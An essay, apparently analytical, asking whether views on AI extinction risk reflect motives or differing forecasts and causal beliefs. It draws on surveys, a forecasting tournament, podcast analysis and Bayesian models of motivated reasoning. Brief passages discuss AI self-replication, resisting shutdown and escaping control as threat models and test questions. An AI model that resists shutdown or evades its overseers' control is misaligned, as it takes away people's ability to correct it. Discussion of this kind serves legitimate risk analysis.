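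The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will give up some revenue over a safety defect. It is much weaker evidence that anyone there expects extinction, because a company that only wanted to avoid lawsuits and angry customers might have done the same.

A critic could call the cancellation an advertisement too, since it makes OpenAI look responsible. Gary Marcus came close to this in June, when he described both companies' talk of a possible slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to address the public backlash. He may be right, but if frightening the public, reassuring it, launching a model and cancelling one all count as marketing, no behaviour could count against the theory. Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in conspiracy theories, warns against this kind of reasoning in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form of conspiracy theories* (2026). He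 considers it reasonable to suspect AI companies of serving themselves, but not to reinterpret contrary evidence as further proof of a plot. One of his examples is from the other side of the argument. Donald Trump called warnings about rogue AI a "hoax" and efforts to restrict AI a conspiracy that would benefit China.

In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport argues that the companies are in the wrong whether or not they believe their own warnings. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. If AI companies believe their warnings, he says, they should stop and devote all their resources to stopping everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

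Newport leaves out the possibility that people at the companies sincerely believe both that AI is dangerous and that a less careful competitor would build it anyway. Coxon described his former colleagues in much this way. The second belief deserves more suspicion than the warnings do, because it lets a worried employee keep her job, salary and shares. Any motivated reasoning at Anthropic or OpenAI may well be in the reasons people give for continuing to build AI.

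Some of the best-known warnings come from people with no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. Ball reports that Hinton recently called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the same danger, in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. So a wish to sell chatbots can't explain where the idea came from, though it might explain why companies repeat it.

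### Loyalty, reputation and self-selection

People who warn about AI without selling anything may still lose reputation or income if they change their minds. In 2025 Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who lead a research institute devoted to AI risk, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would be embarrassing to retract such a categorical claim. Younger researchers have less of a reputation to defend, but their income may depend on believing that AI is dangerous. The foundation Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research, according to *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). A researcher who lives on such a grant and comes to think the danger is negligible would have to look for other work.

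Such a motive could have a large effect even if every judgment it influenced looked reasonable. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and that each has a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the six chances gives a risk of about 1.6%. If she would rather the risk were high and rounds each chance up to 60%, she gets about 4.7%. A colleague who would rather it were low and rounds each down to 40% gets about 0.4%, less than a eleventh of her estimate.

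Self-selection can produce a similar gap without any motive. If 1,000 computer scientists read the arguments, and 900 put the risk at 2% while the other 100 put it at 32%, their average is 5%. If only the 100 think the problem is worth a change of career, a journalist who interviews safety researchers will hear 32% from all of them. Each of them may have reasoned honestly, and they may be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the people who disagreed never joined the field.

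A survey cited in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) gives some indirect evidence about how much selection matters. The median machine learning researcher surveyed put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. Most people in that field don't work on safety, so selection into safety research can't account for this figure, though it could help to explain why people like Hubinger give higher ones. Machine learning researchers also select themselves, presumably in the other direction, since few people would enter a field they expected to cause such an outcome.

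Evidence about group pressure among safety researchers is even thinner. The closest is the experiment on sorting shapes, which did not involve AI. A study could ask researchers for anonymous estimates of the risk before they join a safety organisation, a year later, and again after they leave. If safety organisations mainly attract people who are already worried, the estimates should be high from the start, whereas if group pressure is the cause, they should rise after people join and perhaps fall after they leave.

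Loyalty can also keep people quiet. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting the authorities to safety risks. At a company that does this, an employee who wants to please her employer will play down the danger.

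### Critics whose work AI threatens

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of academics and students including the philosopher Joshua May, suspect motivated reasoning among both AI's promoters and its critics. They think AI executives have come to believe their own hype, and that intellectuals and artists, whose income and status AI threatens, feel a strong need to condemn it and have become less careful about which arguments they accept. In their view, writers and commentators who supply such arguments gain attention for doing so. People whose jobs are safe then adopt the same opinions, partly because they reasonably trust those around them and partly because opposing AI has become a way to signal good morals.

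One of their examples is the claim that using chatbots damages the climate. By their figures, a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, less than a thousandth of the 14 tonnes the average American is responsible for. They add that data centres existed for decades before people worried about them, and that the worry grew only after AI had become unpopular for other reasons.

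Kumar and colleagues' other telling example is copyright. Intellectuals used to defend music sharing, remixes and fan fiction against strict copyright law, but many now call it theft when a company trains a model on their work. Abandoning a principle just as it starts to cost you money is better evidence of a motive than arguing badly. But an illustrator could consistently defend teenagers who share songs while objecting to a huge company that copies her pictures to compete with her. People may also have started worrying about data centres because companies started building many more of them. Kumar and colleagues themselves take seriously a projection that AI's environmental impact will double or triple within five years.

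They offer examples rather than measurements, but their claim would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could show illustrators and plumbers two equally flawed arguments, one against AI and one for it. If a threatened livelihood lowers people's standards, the illustrators should miss the flaw in the argument against AI more often than the plumbers, and be at least as good at spotting the flaw in the argument for it.

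The result would have little bearing on extinction, which Kumar and colleagues list among the worries that deserve more attention. They also say that a critic's motives don't refute the critic's arguments, and they spend most of their essay on the arguments.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many people who worry about what AI is doing now see talk of extinction as a diversion. The linguist Emily Bender says AI companies point to a threat to humanity so that people will overlook environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026)). The editors of Nature had made a similar complaint in 2023, in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, where they called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument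 from articles like these. It comes to five claims:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy, where they argue that companies should regulate themselves.
3. It lets AI companies steer public debate toward future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.
5. If it does these things, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

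Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of these claims. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives were powerful in policy debates long before anyone discussed extinction, and they generally used that power to play risks down. Google's chief executive publicly called biased pictures from one of its models "unacceptable", which a company wouldn't do if it wanted people to think only about the distant future. California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. As for the fifth claim, attention isn't always fixed, and worry about one danger of AI may make people more alert to others.

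Most of this shows only that the claims lack evidence, which doesn't make them false. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Readers who discount arguments from interested parties should somewhat discount this one, as well as those of Loi and Kayser-Bril, who write for AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on AI's present harms.

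Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, each group about a single topic: AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated various risks and benefits of AI. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have rated present harms as less serious than the control group did.

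Headlines about extinction generally didn't distract people from AI's present harms. They made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also made people think AI slightly more capable of causing present harms. In all groups, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely, and after they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was small and in the opposite direction. The earlier result was probably due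 to chance, though a small distraction effect remains possible.

Research by advocacy groups also suggests that the thought of extinction doesn't displace people's other worries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reported that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. But they were writing almost a year before Coxon's posts, and the public may respond differently now.

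The experiments can't show whether warnings about long-term risks draw legislators' and funders' attention away from present ones. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas a legislator may hear about extinction from lobbyists and constituents for years. Participants can also rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a legislature has limited days for hearings and a foundation can't spend the same dollar on two problems. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation as open questions.

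The evidence that the industry's warnings influenced legislators is mostly circumstantial. Kayser-Bril points out that an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 didn't list societal collapse among AI's risks. By September 2023, the Commission's president was repeating the industry's words about extinction in a speech. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. But ChatGPT appeared between the earlier documents and her speech, and it could have changed what politicians worried about without any strategy by the companies. In Britain, the House of Lords warned that fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, so at least some legislators were alert to that risk.

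Loi and colleagues describe a more specific route of influence in the United States. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people worried about extinction had access to an important senator, but it doesn't establish that Heinrich neglected present harms as a result. Researchers could test that by comparing the hearings and bills of legislators who had such advisers with those of similar legislators who didn't.

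It is hard to know what funders would otherwise have done with their money. Open Philanthropy's $336 million would have paid for a lot of work on deepfakes and biased software. But Open Philanthropy grew out of a charity evaluator whose founders belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good. If the funder had not worried about AI, it might have spent the money on malaria instead.

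## The case that the two sides disagree about premises, not motives

Most people who argue about AI risk believe their disagreement is about AI itself, and they may be right. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly, with engineers fixing its faults along the way, will think extinction unlikely, while someone who expects AI to improve quickly and resist correction will think extinction much more likely. Both can reach their conclusions from these expectations, without a hidden wish to believe them.

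People who think the two sides disagree about premises can accept that companies want money and that frightened people want comfort. They claim only that these motives explain little of the disagreement, and that accusations of denial or hype distract from the forecasts and beliefs about causes that divide the two sides. The two sides can debate an assumption, such as that AI will improve slowly, but an accusation of denial is hard to answer.

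### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026), Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong tried to locate the disagreements using transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show whose guests include many leading AI researchers and executives. The transcripts cover all but two of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke it down into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced the final one.

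The models also added premises that guests had left unstated, and sorted every premise into one of five types. For each topic, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and checked whether one person could hold both. On existential risk, 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. For those contradictory pairs, the models looked for the premises that clashed and separated root disagreements from those that settling a root would resolve.

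| Type of premise | Example from the podcast | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Better AI systems are also easier to control | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs forever | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
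| Definition | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science | about 5% | about 4% |

Causes and forecasts account for about two thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk. Guests talked a great deal about present and past facts but rarely disagreed about them. Values account for only 11.1%, and some of those disagreements are about standards of evidence, such as the investor Marc Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof, rather than what people want to happen.

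The method can detect a clash of values where there is one. In the debate about AI companions, about a third of the disagreements were over values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded an AI companion company, said that talking to AI can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute that, but thought real human company was better. But this debate was small, and the higher share of value disagreements could be due to chance.

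The 9,182 pairs are also less evidence than they seem, because they come from only 193 conclusions, each appearing in many pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated their margins of error, and the main result held. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. But they were checking whether the models had reported the arguments correctly, which is easier than deciding which of two people's disagreements underlies the others.

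### How LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree

One pair is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety. LeCun concluded that people overstate the risk of catastrophe and that gradual development can manage it, while Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence.

LeCun expects engineers to build a system about as smart as a cat, add guardrails, and then build something a little smarter. He compares this to jet engines, which became safe through decades of adjustment rather than the discovery of a general theory of safety. He expects many organisations to have powerful AI, so if one system goes rogue, people can use others against it. If an AI tries to manipulate someone, he thinks that person's own AI assistant will block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail. In his view, people have always found countermeasures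 to new technologies.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that because a superintelligence would keep learning and rewriting itself, its developers would need to write the most complex software ever made without any bugs and keep it that way for a century or more. Mathematical proofs can increase confidence in software but never provide certainty, especially when the software can change itself or store parts of itself elsewhere. People can recover from ordinary security failures and learn from them, but they couldn't do so after extinction.

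The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which they classed as roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast);
- whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones before the damage becomes permanent (a cause);
- whether the history of successful countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt (a fact).

The other four, including whether jet engines or perpetual motion machines are the better comparison, depend on the forecast about gradual improvement. The last two roots overlap because both involve Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance. The one classed as a fact is also partly a forecast, because people can agree about every past countermeasure and still disagree about the next one. Neither man thinks extinction would be acceptable.

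Research on AI systems might help people work out whether a good AI system could stop a bad one in time. Speculating about motives would not, though it would be easy, since LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time and Yampolskiy has written a book arguing that AI is uncontrollable.

### Motives can affect forecasts

Koçak and colleagues analysed what people say and made no claim about why they say it. A guest's public reasons may differ from the ones that persuaded him. They also studied a single podcast, whose guests mostly know a lot about technology and have hours to explain themselves. The data don't include people who laugh at the subject and walk away, whose reactions PauseAI wanted to explain.

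These results are also roughly what motivated reasoning would produce. Kunda found that people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. A guest who wanted AI to be safe would have trouble denying that a model had passed a test yesterday, but could easily expect progress to slow down next year. If motives affect opinions about AI, they should therefore do so mainly through forecasts and beliefs about causes. An interview may not show whether a guest's views come from a motive or from a different prior.

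In one of the smaller findings, guests from industry were less likely than others to reach pessimistic conclusions, which fits poorly with the theory that companies advertise danger. The difference could come from self-selection, or from a wish among people in industry to think well of their own work.

The two sides can disagree about premises even if motives also play a part. Even if a wish led LeCun to expect gradual progress, that expectation is still what separates him from Yampolskiy, and evidence about the pace of progress is still relevant to it. Koçak and colleagues think that more evidence can reduce disagreements about forecasts and causes, whereas disagreements about values need negotiation. They also warn that disagreements about forecasts and causes may harden into conflicts of identity.

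### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried experts

If people disagree only because they have never properly heard the other side, a long and serious conversation should bring them closer together. A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 gave some reason to doubt this. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars) put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, but critics replied that many participants had barely encountered the arguments.

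*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, including safety researchers. For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other group, in which both tried to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

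The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

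Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. By the end, each group's list of the other's best arguments was similar to the other's own list. The sceptics also don't seem to have been avoiding an unpleasant thought. They were paid, but people who couldn't bear the subject would probably not have spent 80 hours on it. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. But the organisers had picked people who argued well and cooperated, so the sceptics were probably less defensive than most.

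The participants also looked for questions that events before 2030 would settle and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

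The arithmetic of probability partly requires such a small change, though it may look stubborn. If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must average 0.1%. She can therefore give herself at most a 10% chance of raising her estimate to 1%, since a 20% chance would by itself bring the average to 0.2%. She could still change her mind a great deal if something she thought very unlikely happened.

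The two groups agreed about more than the headline figures suggest. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100 at 90%, and the median worried participant put it at 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge loss of population or widespread misery over the next thousand years, against 40% for the worried group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

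These dates rested on different assumptions about the world. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing every human would be very hard, and that long theoretical arguments are a poor guide to the future. The worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived, and it was more willing to trust an argument with many steps. Neither starting point is obviously foolish, and eight weeks of argument about AI could hardly settle how far to trust theory in general.

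The Forecasting Research Institute didn't rule out motives, and cited Kunda in raising the possibility that factors unrelated to evidence affected the forecasts. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. That could be loyalty, but the institute thought it more likely that people would sensibly infer their peers had learned something new.

Experts in other fields also often keep their opinions after working with an opponent. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. The failure to agree about AI is therefore poor evidence that either group was unusually defensive.

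### Explaining a belief instead of answering it

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from rather than what supports it. A researcher who first worried about AI after watching a film about killer robots may now have good reasons to worry.

The writer C. S. Lewis complained about a common form of this mistake in a 1941 essay. He imagined a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sums, because studying the man's psychology can't show whether the money is there. If the sums are wrong, it may then be interesting to ask whether a wish caused the error.

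Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to the habit of attributing a person's view to a motive without checking the argument for it. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who as a child hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concludes that he will never need to refute anyone.

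Both sides of the argument over AI attribute their opponents' views to motives. But saying that Yampolskiy only wants to sell books does not show how to control a superintelligence, and saying that LeCun was only protecting Meta does not show that AI will improve suddenly. Both explanations assume that the opponent is wrong, which is the point in dispute.

It is also too easy to find a motive. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) calls arguments about an opponent's bias unproductive and even toxic, partly because everyone is biased all the time. Geoffrey Hinton could deny the danger of AI because he is proud of his life's work, or exaggerate it because he wants that work to be the most important in history. An Anthropic employee could play down the danger to keep a clear conscience or play it up to impress investors. If a critic can find a motive whatever Hinton says, finding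 one is no evidence of whether he is right.

Some motives are stronger than others. A tobacco company in 1953 had far more to gain from denying the harm of cigarettes than most doctors had from reporting it. But anyone who claims that one side of the AI debate is more biased needs to measure the bias on both sides, not just list the other side's possible motives.

### When a speaker's motive matters

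Anyone can check the sums of Lewis's bank customer, but much of the argument over AI risk depends on people's word, so it is fair to ask what they have to gain. Suppose Dana works for an AI company and says that its private tests found no dangerous behaviour. She would be 95% likely to say this if it were true, but because she wants to keep her job, she would be 76% likely to say it even if it were false. The Bayes factor is 95/76, or 1.25. An outside inspector with nothing at stake might be 95% likely to say it if it were true and only 5% likely if it were false, which gives a factor of 19. A listener who initially thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should move to about 56% after hearing it from Dana, or to 95% after hearing it from the inspector.

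A motive can make Dana's statement nearly worthless, but it doesn't make the statement evidence that the tests found something. People discussing AI often make the mistake of treating a self-interested claim as evidence for its opposite. Even if the companies' warnings about extinction are pure marketing, they are no reason to feel safe.

Now suppose Dana publishes the tests so that anyone can run them. Her job then matters only a little, because other people can check the results. Her motive is still a reason to look for missing tests, since she may have published only the ones that the model passed. After looking for those, a sensible reader would judge the model by the results.

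Public warnings usually mix testimony with argument. Coxon gave testimony when he reported what his colleagues believed, but he also argued that competition makes companies careless, which other people could judge from what they know about competition. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is closer to testimony for a reader who sees only the number. If he set out the steps that led to it, the reader could dispute each one and worry less about his employer.

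Few people have time to check every step of an argument about machines that don't exist yet. They have to trust someone, so they can't ignore motives altogether. But they can also ask who has been right before.

### Scoring forecasts

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that most people had expected AI to improve too slowly (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but the things they predicted within six months generally happened within six to 18 months.

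The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them in September 2026. When former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted such progress in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

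Todd also scored his own forecasts. He had expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a major unsolved problem by the end of 2027. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

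He didn't need to guess anyone's motives for any of this, and guessing would probably have misled people. Company leaders have an obvious financial reason to exaggerate progress and superforecasters have almost none, so a reader who judged forecasts by motive would have trusted the superforecasters and ended up further from the truth.

Other researchers have found a similar error over a longer period. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It reported that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, but that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all.

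People can score alarming forecasts in the same way. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI companies building superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described, which they later revised to about 75%. They reported this shortfall even though they might have preferred to find that they were exactly right.

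Sceptics' predictions are just as easy to check. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu looked at a 2024 talk in which Zitron, a prominent critic of AI, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue then rose from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025. Luu also described his investments in some detail because AI sceptics often accuse people who disagree with them of being self-interested liars, but readers can check Meta's revenue regardless of what he owns.

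These scores are a limited guide to who is right about extinction. Many of the forecasts were wrong because AI began improving faster in 2024 and kept doing so, which makes them closer to one mistake than to many. AI could next improve more slowly than forecasters expect. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, though anyone who suspects he chose unfairly can score others.

More importantly, most of these forecasts were about what AI can do, and a more capable AI is not necessarily more dangerous. Fast progress counts against the sceptics who expected AI to take centuries to overtake people, but much less against those who think a very capable AI would have no reason to kill everyone, or would find it too hard. To test those beliefs, researchers would need people on both sides to forecast AI behaviour, such as how often systems will resist being shut down.

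## Can motives be told apart from different starting beliefs?

Scoring forecasts can show that someone was wrong, but not whether they were wrong because of what they wished were true. Watching how they respond to evidence may not settle this either. An engineer who barely changes his mind after a strong warning about AI may be protecting himself, or he may have started with different beliefs. In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, the political scientist Andrew Little proved that, for a natural model of how motives affect beliefs, the two explanations can't be told apart this way. Anyone with a directional motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person who has no motive, starts from a different prior, and holds exactly the same beliefs whatever evidence arrives.

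### The same belief with and without a motive

A person without a directional motive combines a prior with a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true. Little's model adds a third term:

belief ∝ prior × likelihood × motive weight

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula multiplies the three terms for each possibility, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. A possibility the person has no feelings about gets a motive weight of 1, and an unwelcome one gets a weight below 1.

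Suppose Erik works for an AI company and would hate to believe that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. The evidence he has seen supports a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. He then reads a warning with a Bayes factor of 4. Without a motive, he would move to odds of 4 to 4, or 50%. But he puts a motive weight of 1/4 on the unwelcome claim, which brings the odds back to 1 to 4, or 20%.

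Fay has no stake in AI and doesn't mind what the answer is. She starts out more doubtful, at 5.9%, or odds of 1 to 16. The warning multiplies her odds by 4, so she also ends up at 20%.

Asking Erik for his opinion before he reads the warning doesn't expose him. His motive was already at work then, so he would have said 5.9%, like Fay. Further warnings don't separate them either, if each has a Bayes factor of 4:

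| | Before any warning | After one | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague with Erik's evidence and no motive | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99.6% |
| Erik | 5.9% | 20% | 50% | 98.5% |
| Fay | 5.9% | 20% | 50% | 98.5% |

Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, derives the motive weight from a compromise between accuracy and comfort. A belief becomes less plausible as it moves away from what the evidence supports, and more pleasant as it assigns less probability to bad outcomes. For Erik, accepting the full 50% and denying the danger completely each have a total penalty of 0.69 on Bronnikov's scale, while 20% has a penalty of only 0.47. A motive of this kind therefore weakens a belief without eliminating it, much as Kunda found in experiments. It also has the most effect on people who are unsure. The weight that moves Erik from 50% to 20% would move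 someone who was 99% sure only to 96%.

Little's result means that Erik's critics can't prove he has a motive by pointing to how little he changed his mind, and that Erik can't clear himself by describing a prior that would justify his answer. The same goes for the podcast guests and the forecasting sceptics, however coherent their premises were.

The table is also encouraging, because Erik and his colleague start 14 percentage points apart but are only about one point apart after five warnings. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that a motive that affects only a person's prior is nearly impossible to detect with any study design, but that people with such motives eventually agree if they get enough evidence. If the risk is extinction, that evidence may come too late.

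The proof assumes that a motive gives a fixed weight to each possible state of the world. A motive might also change how a person reads each new piece of evidence, so that Erik treats warnings as weaker than they are and reassurances as stronger. Researchers could detect this if they knew how strong the evidence really was or could switch the motive on and off, but most of the famous experiments met neither condition.

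### What the classic experiments found

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The researchers had invented both studies and swapped their methods for some students, so the same method could produce evidence for deterrence or against it. Students on each side thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing. Both sides said their original views had grown stronger.

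Even an unbiased reader should mark down a study when he has good reason to doubt its result, so bias is not the only possible explanation for why the same method got good or bad marks depending on what it found. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder. He thinks half of all such studies are sound, and that an unsound one is equally likely to come out either way. He then reads a study that found no deterrence. By his estimate, a sound study had only a 20% chance of finding that, compared with 50% for an unsound one, so he should put the chance that the study is sound at 29%. If the same study had found deterrence, he should have put it at 62%. The calculation doesn't depend on what he wants to be true, and an opponent who is 80% sure of the reverse gets the same two numbers the other way round.

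The calculation explains the marks, but not why the students grew more confident. In this example, a finding of deterrence has a Bayes factor of 3 and a finding of no deterrence has one of 1/3. The two cancel out, so a supporter who reads both should be back at 80%. Something else must have pushed the two sides apart, unless the students misjudged how their own views had changed.

In 2006, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge studied how people judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They told participants to set their feelings aside and judge the arguments objectively. Participants with strong opinions and a lot of political knowledge still spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to find fault. They averaged over six critical thoughts per argument they disagreed with and about 0.5 per argument they agreed with.

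It is reasonable to spend longer on a claim that seems wrong. When physicists reported in 2011 that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, other physicists searched hard for a mistake, and the cause turned out to be a badly connected cable. Physicists had not searched nearly as hard for mistakes in experiments that gave the expected speed. A strong prior can therefore justify some of the imbalance that Taber and Lodge found, though a ratio of twelve to one is large, especially on questions where thoughtful people disagree.

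Little and Nunnari found a similar pattern among 1,500 Americans judging real ballot propositions, who rated reasons that agreed with their prior opinions about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale than reasons that didn't. The same participants showed no sign of partisan motives in a test that could distinguish those motives from the effect of prior opinions.

### Distrusting the source

Two honest readers could disagree because they trust different sources. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this point in 2019 about research on climate change, where psychologists often attribute disbelief to directional motives. They found little evidence for that explanation. A person who wants to be right but doubts the scientists, or the newspaper reporting on them, will respond to a climate study in much the same way as someone who wants it to be false.

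In the death penalty example, suppose the supporter thinks that researchers who find no deterrence are mostly campaigners who would have reported that result whatever their data looked like. He then gives their study a Bayes factor of 1. He still gives the study that found deterrence a factor of 3, so reading both takes him from 80% to 92%. An opponent who distrusts the other camp in the same way goes from 20% to 8%. They have read the same two studies and moved further apart, and each has updated correctly given whom they trust.

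Druckman and McGrath thought there was little clear evidence on whether directional motives are common or rare, and that the difference between such motives and different starting beliefs matters for communication. Someone who distrusts AI companies but isn't trying to feel safe might believe a warning from a university scientist, while someone who wants to feel safe might look for something wrong with the scientist.

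Distrust can itself come from a motive, though. Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, gives the example of a newspaper that accuses a politician of abusing her office. Put some numbers on it. A reader thinks it is a toss-up whether she is corrupt, and also a toss-up whether the newspaper is biased against her. A fair newspaper would accuse her only if she were corrupt, while a biased one would accuse her anyway. Once the accusation appears, three possibilities remain, all equally likely:

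- she is corrupt and the newspaper is fair;
- she is corrupt and the newspaper is biased;
- she is honest and the newspaper is biased.

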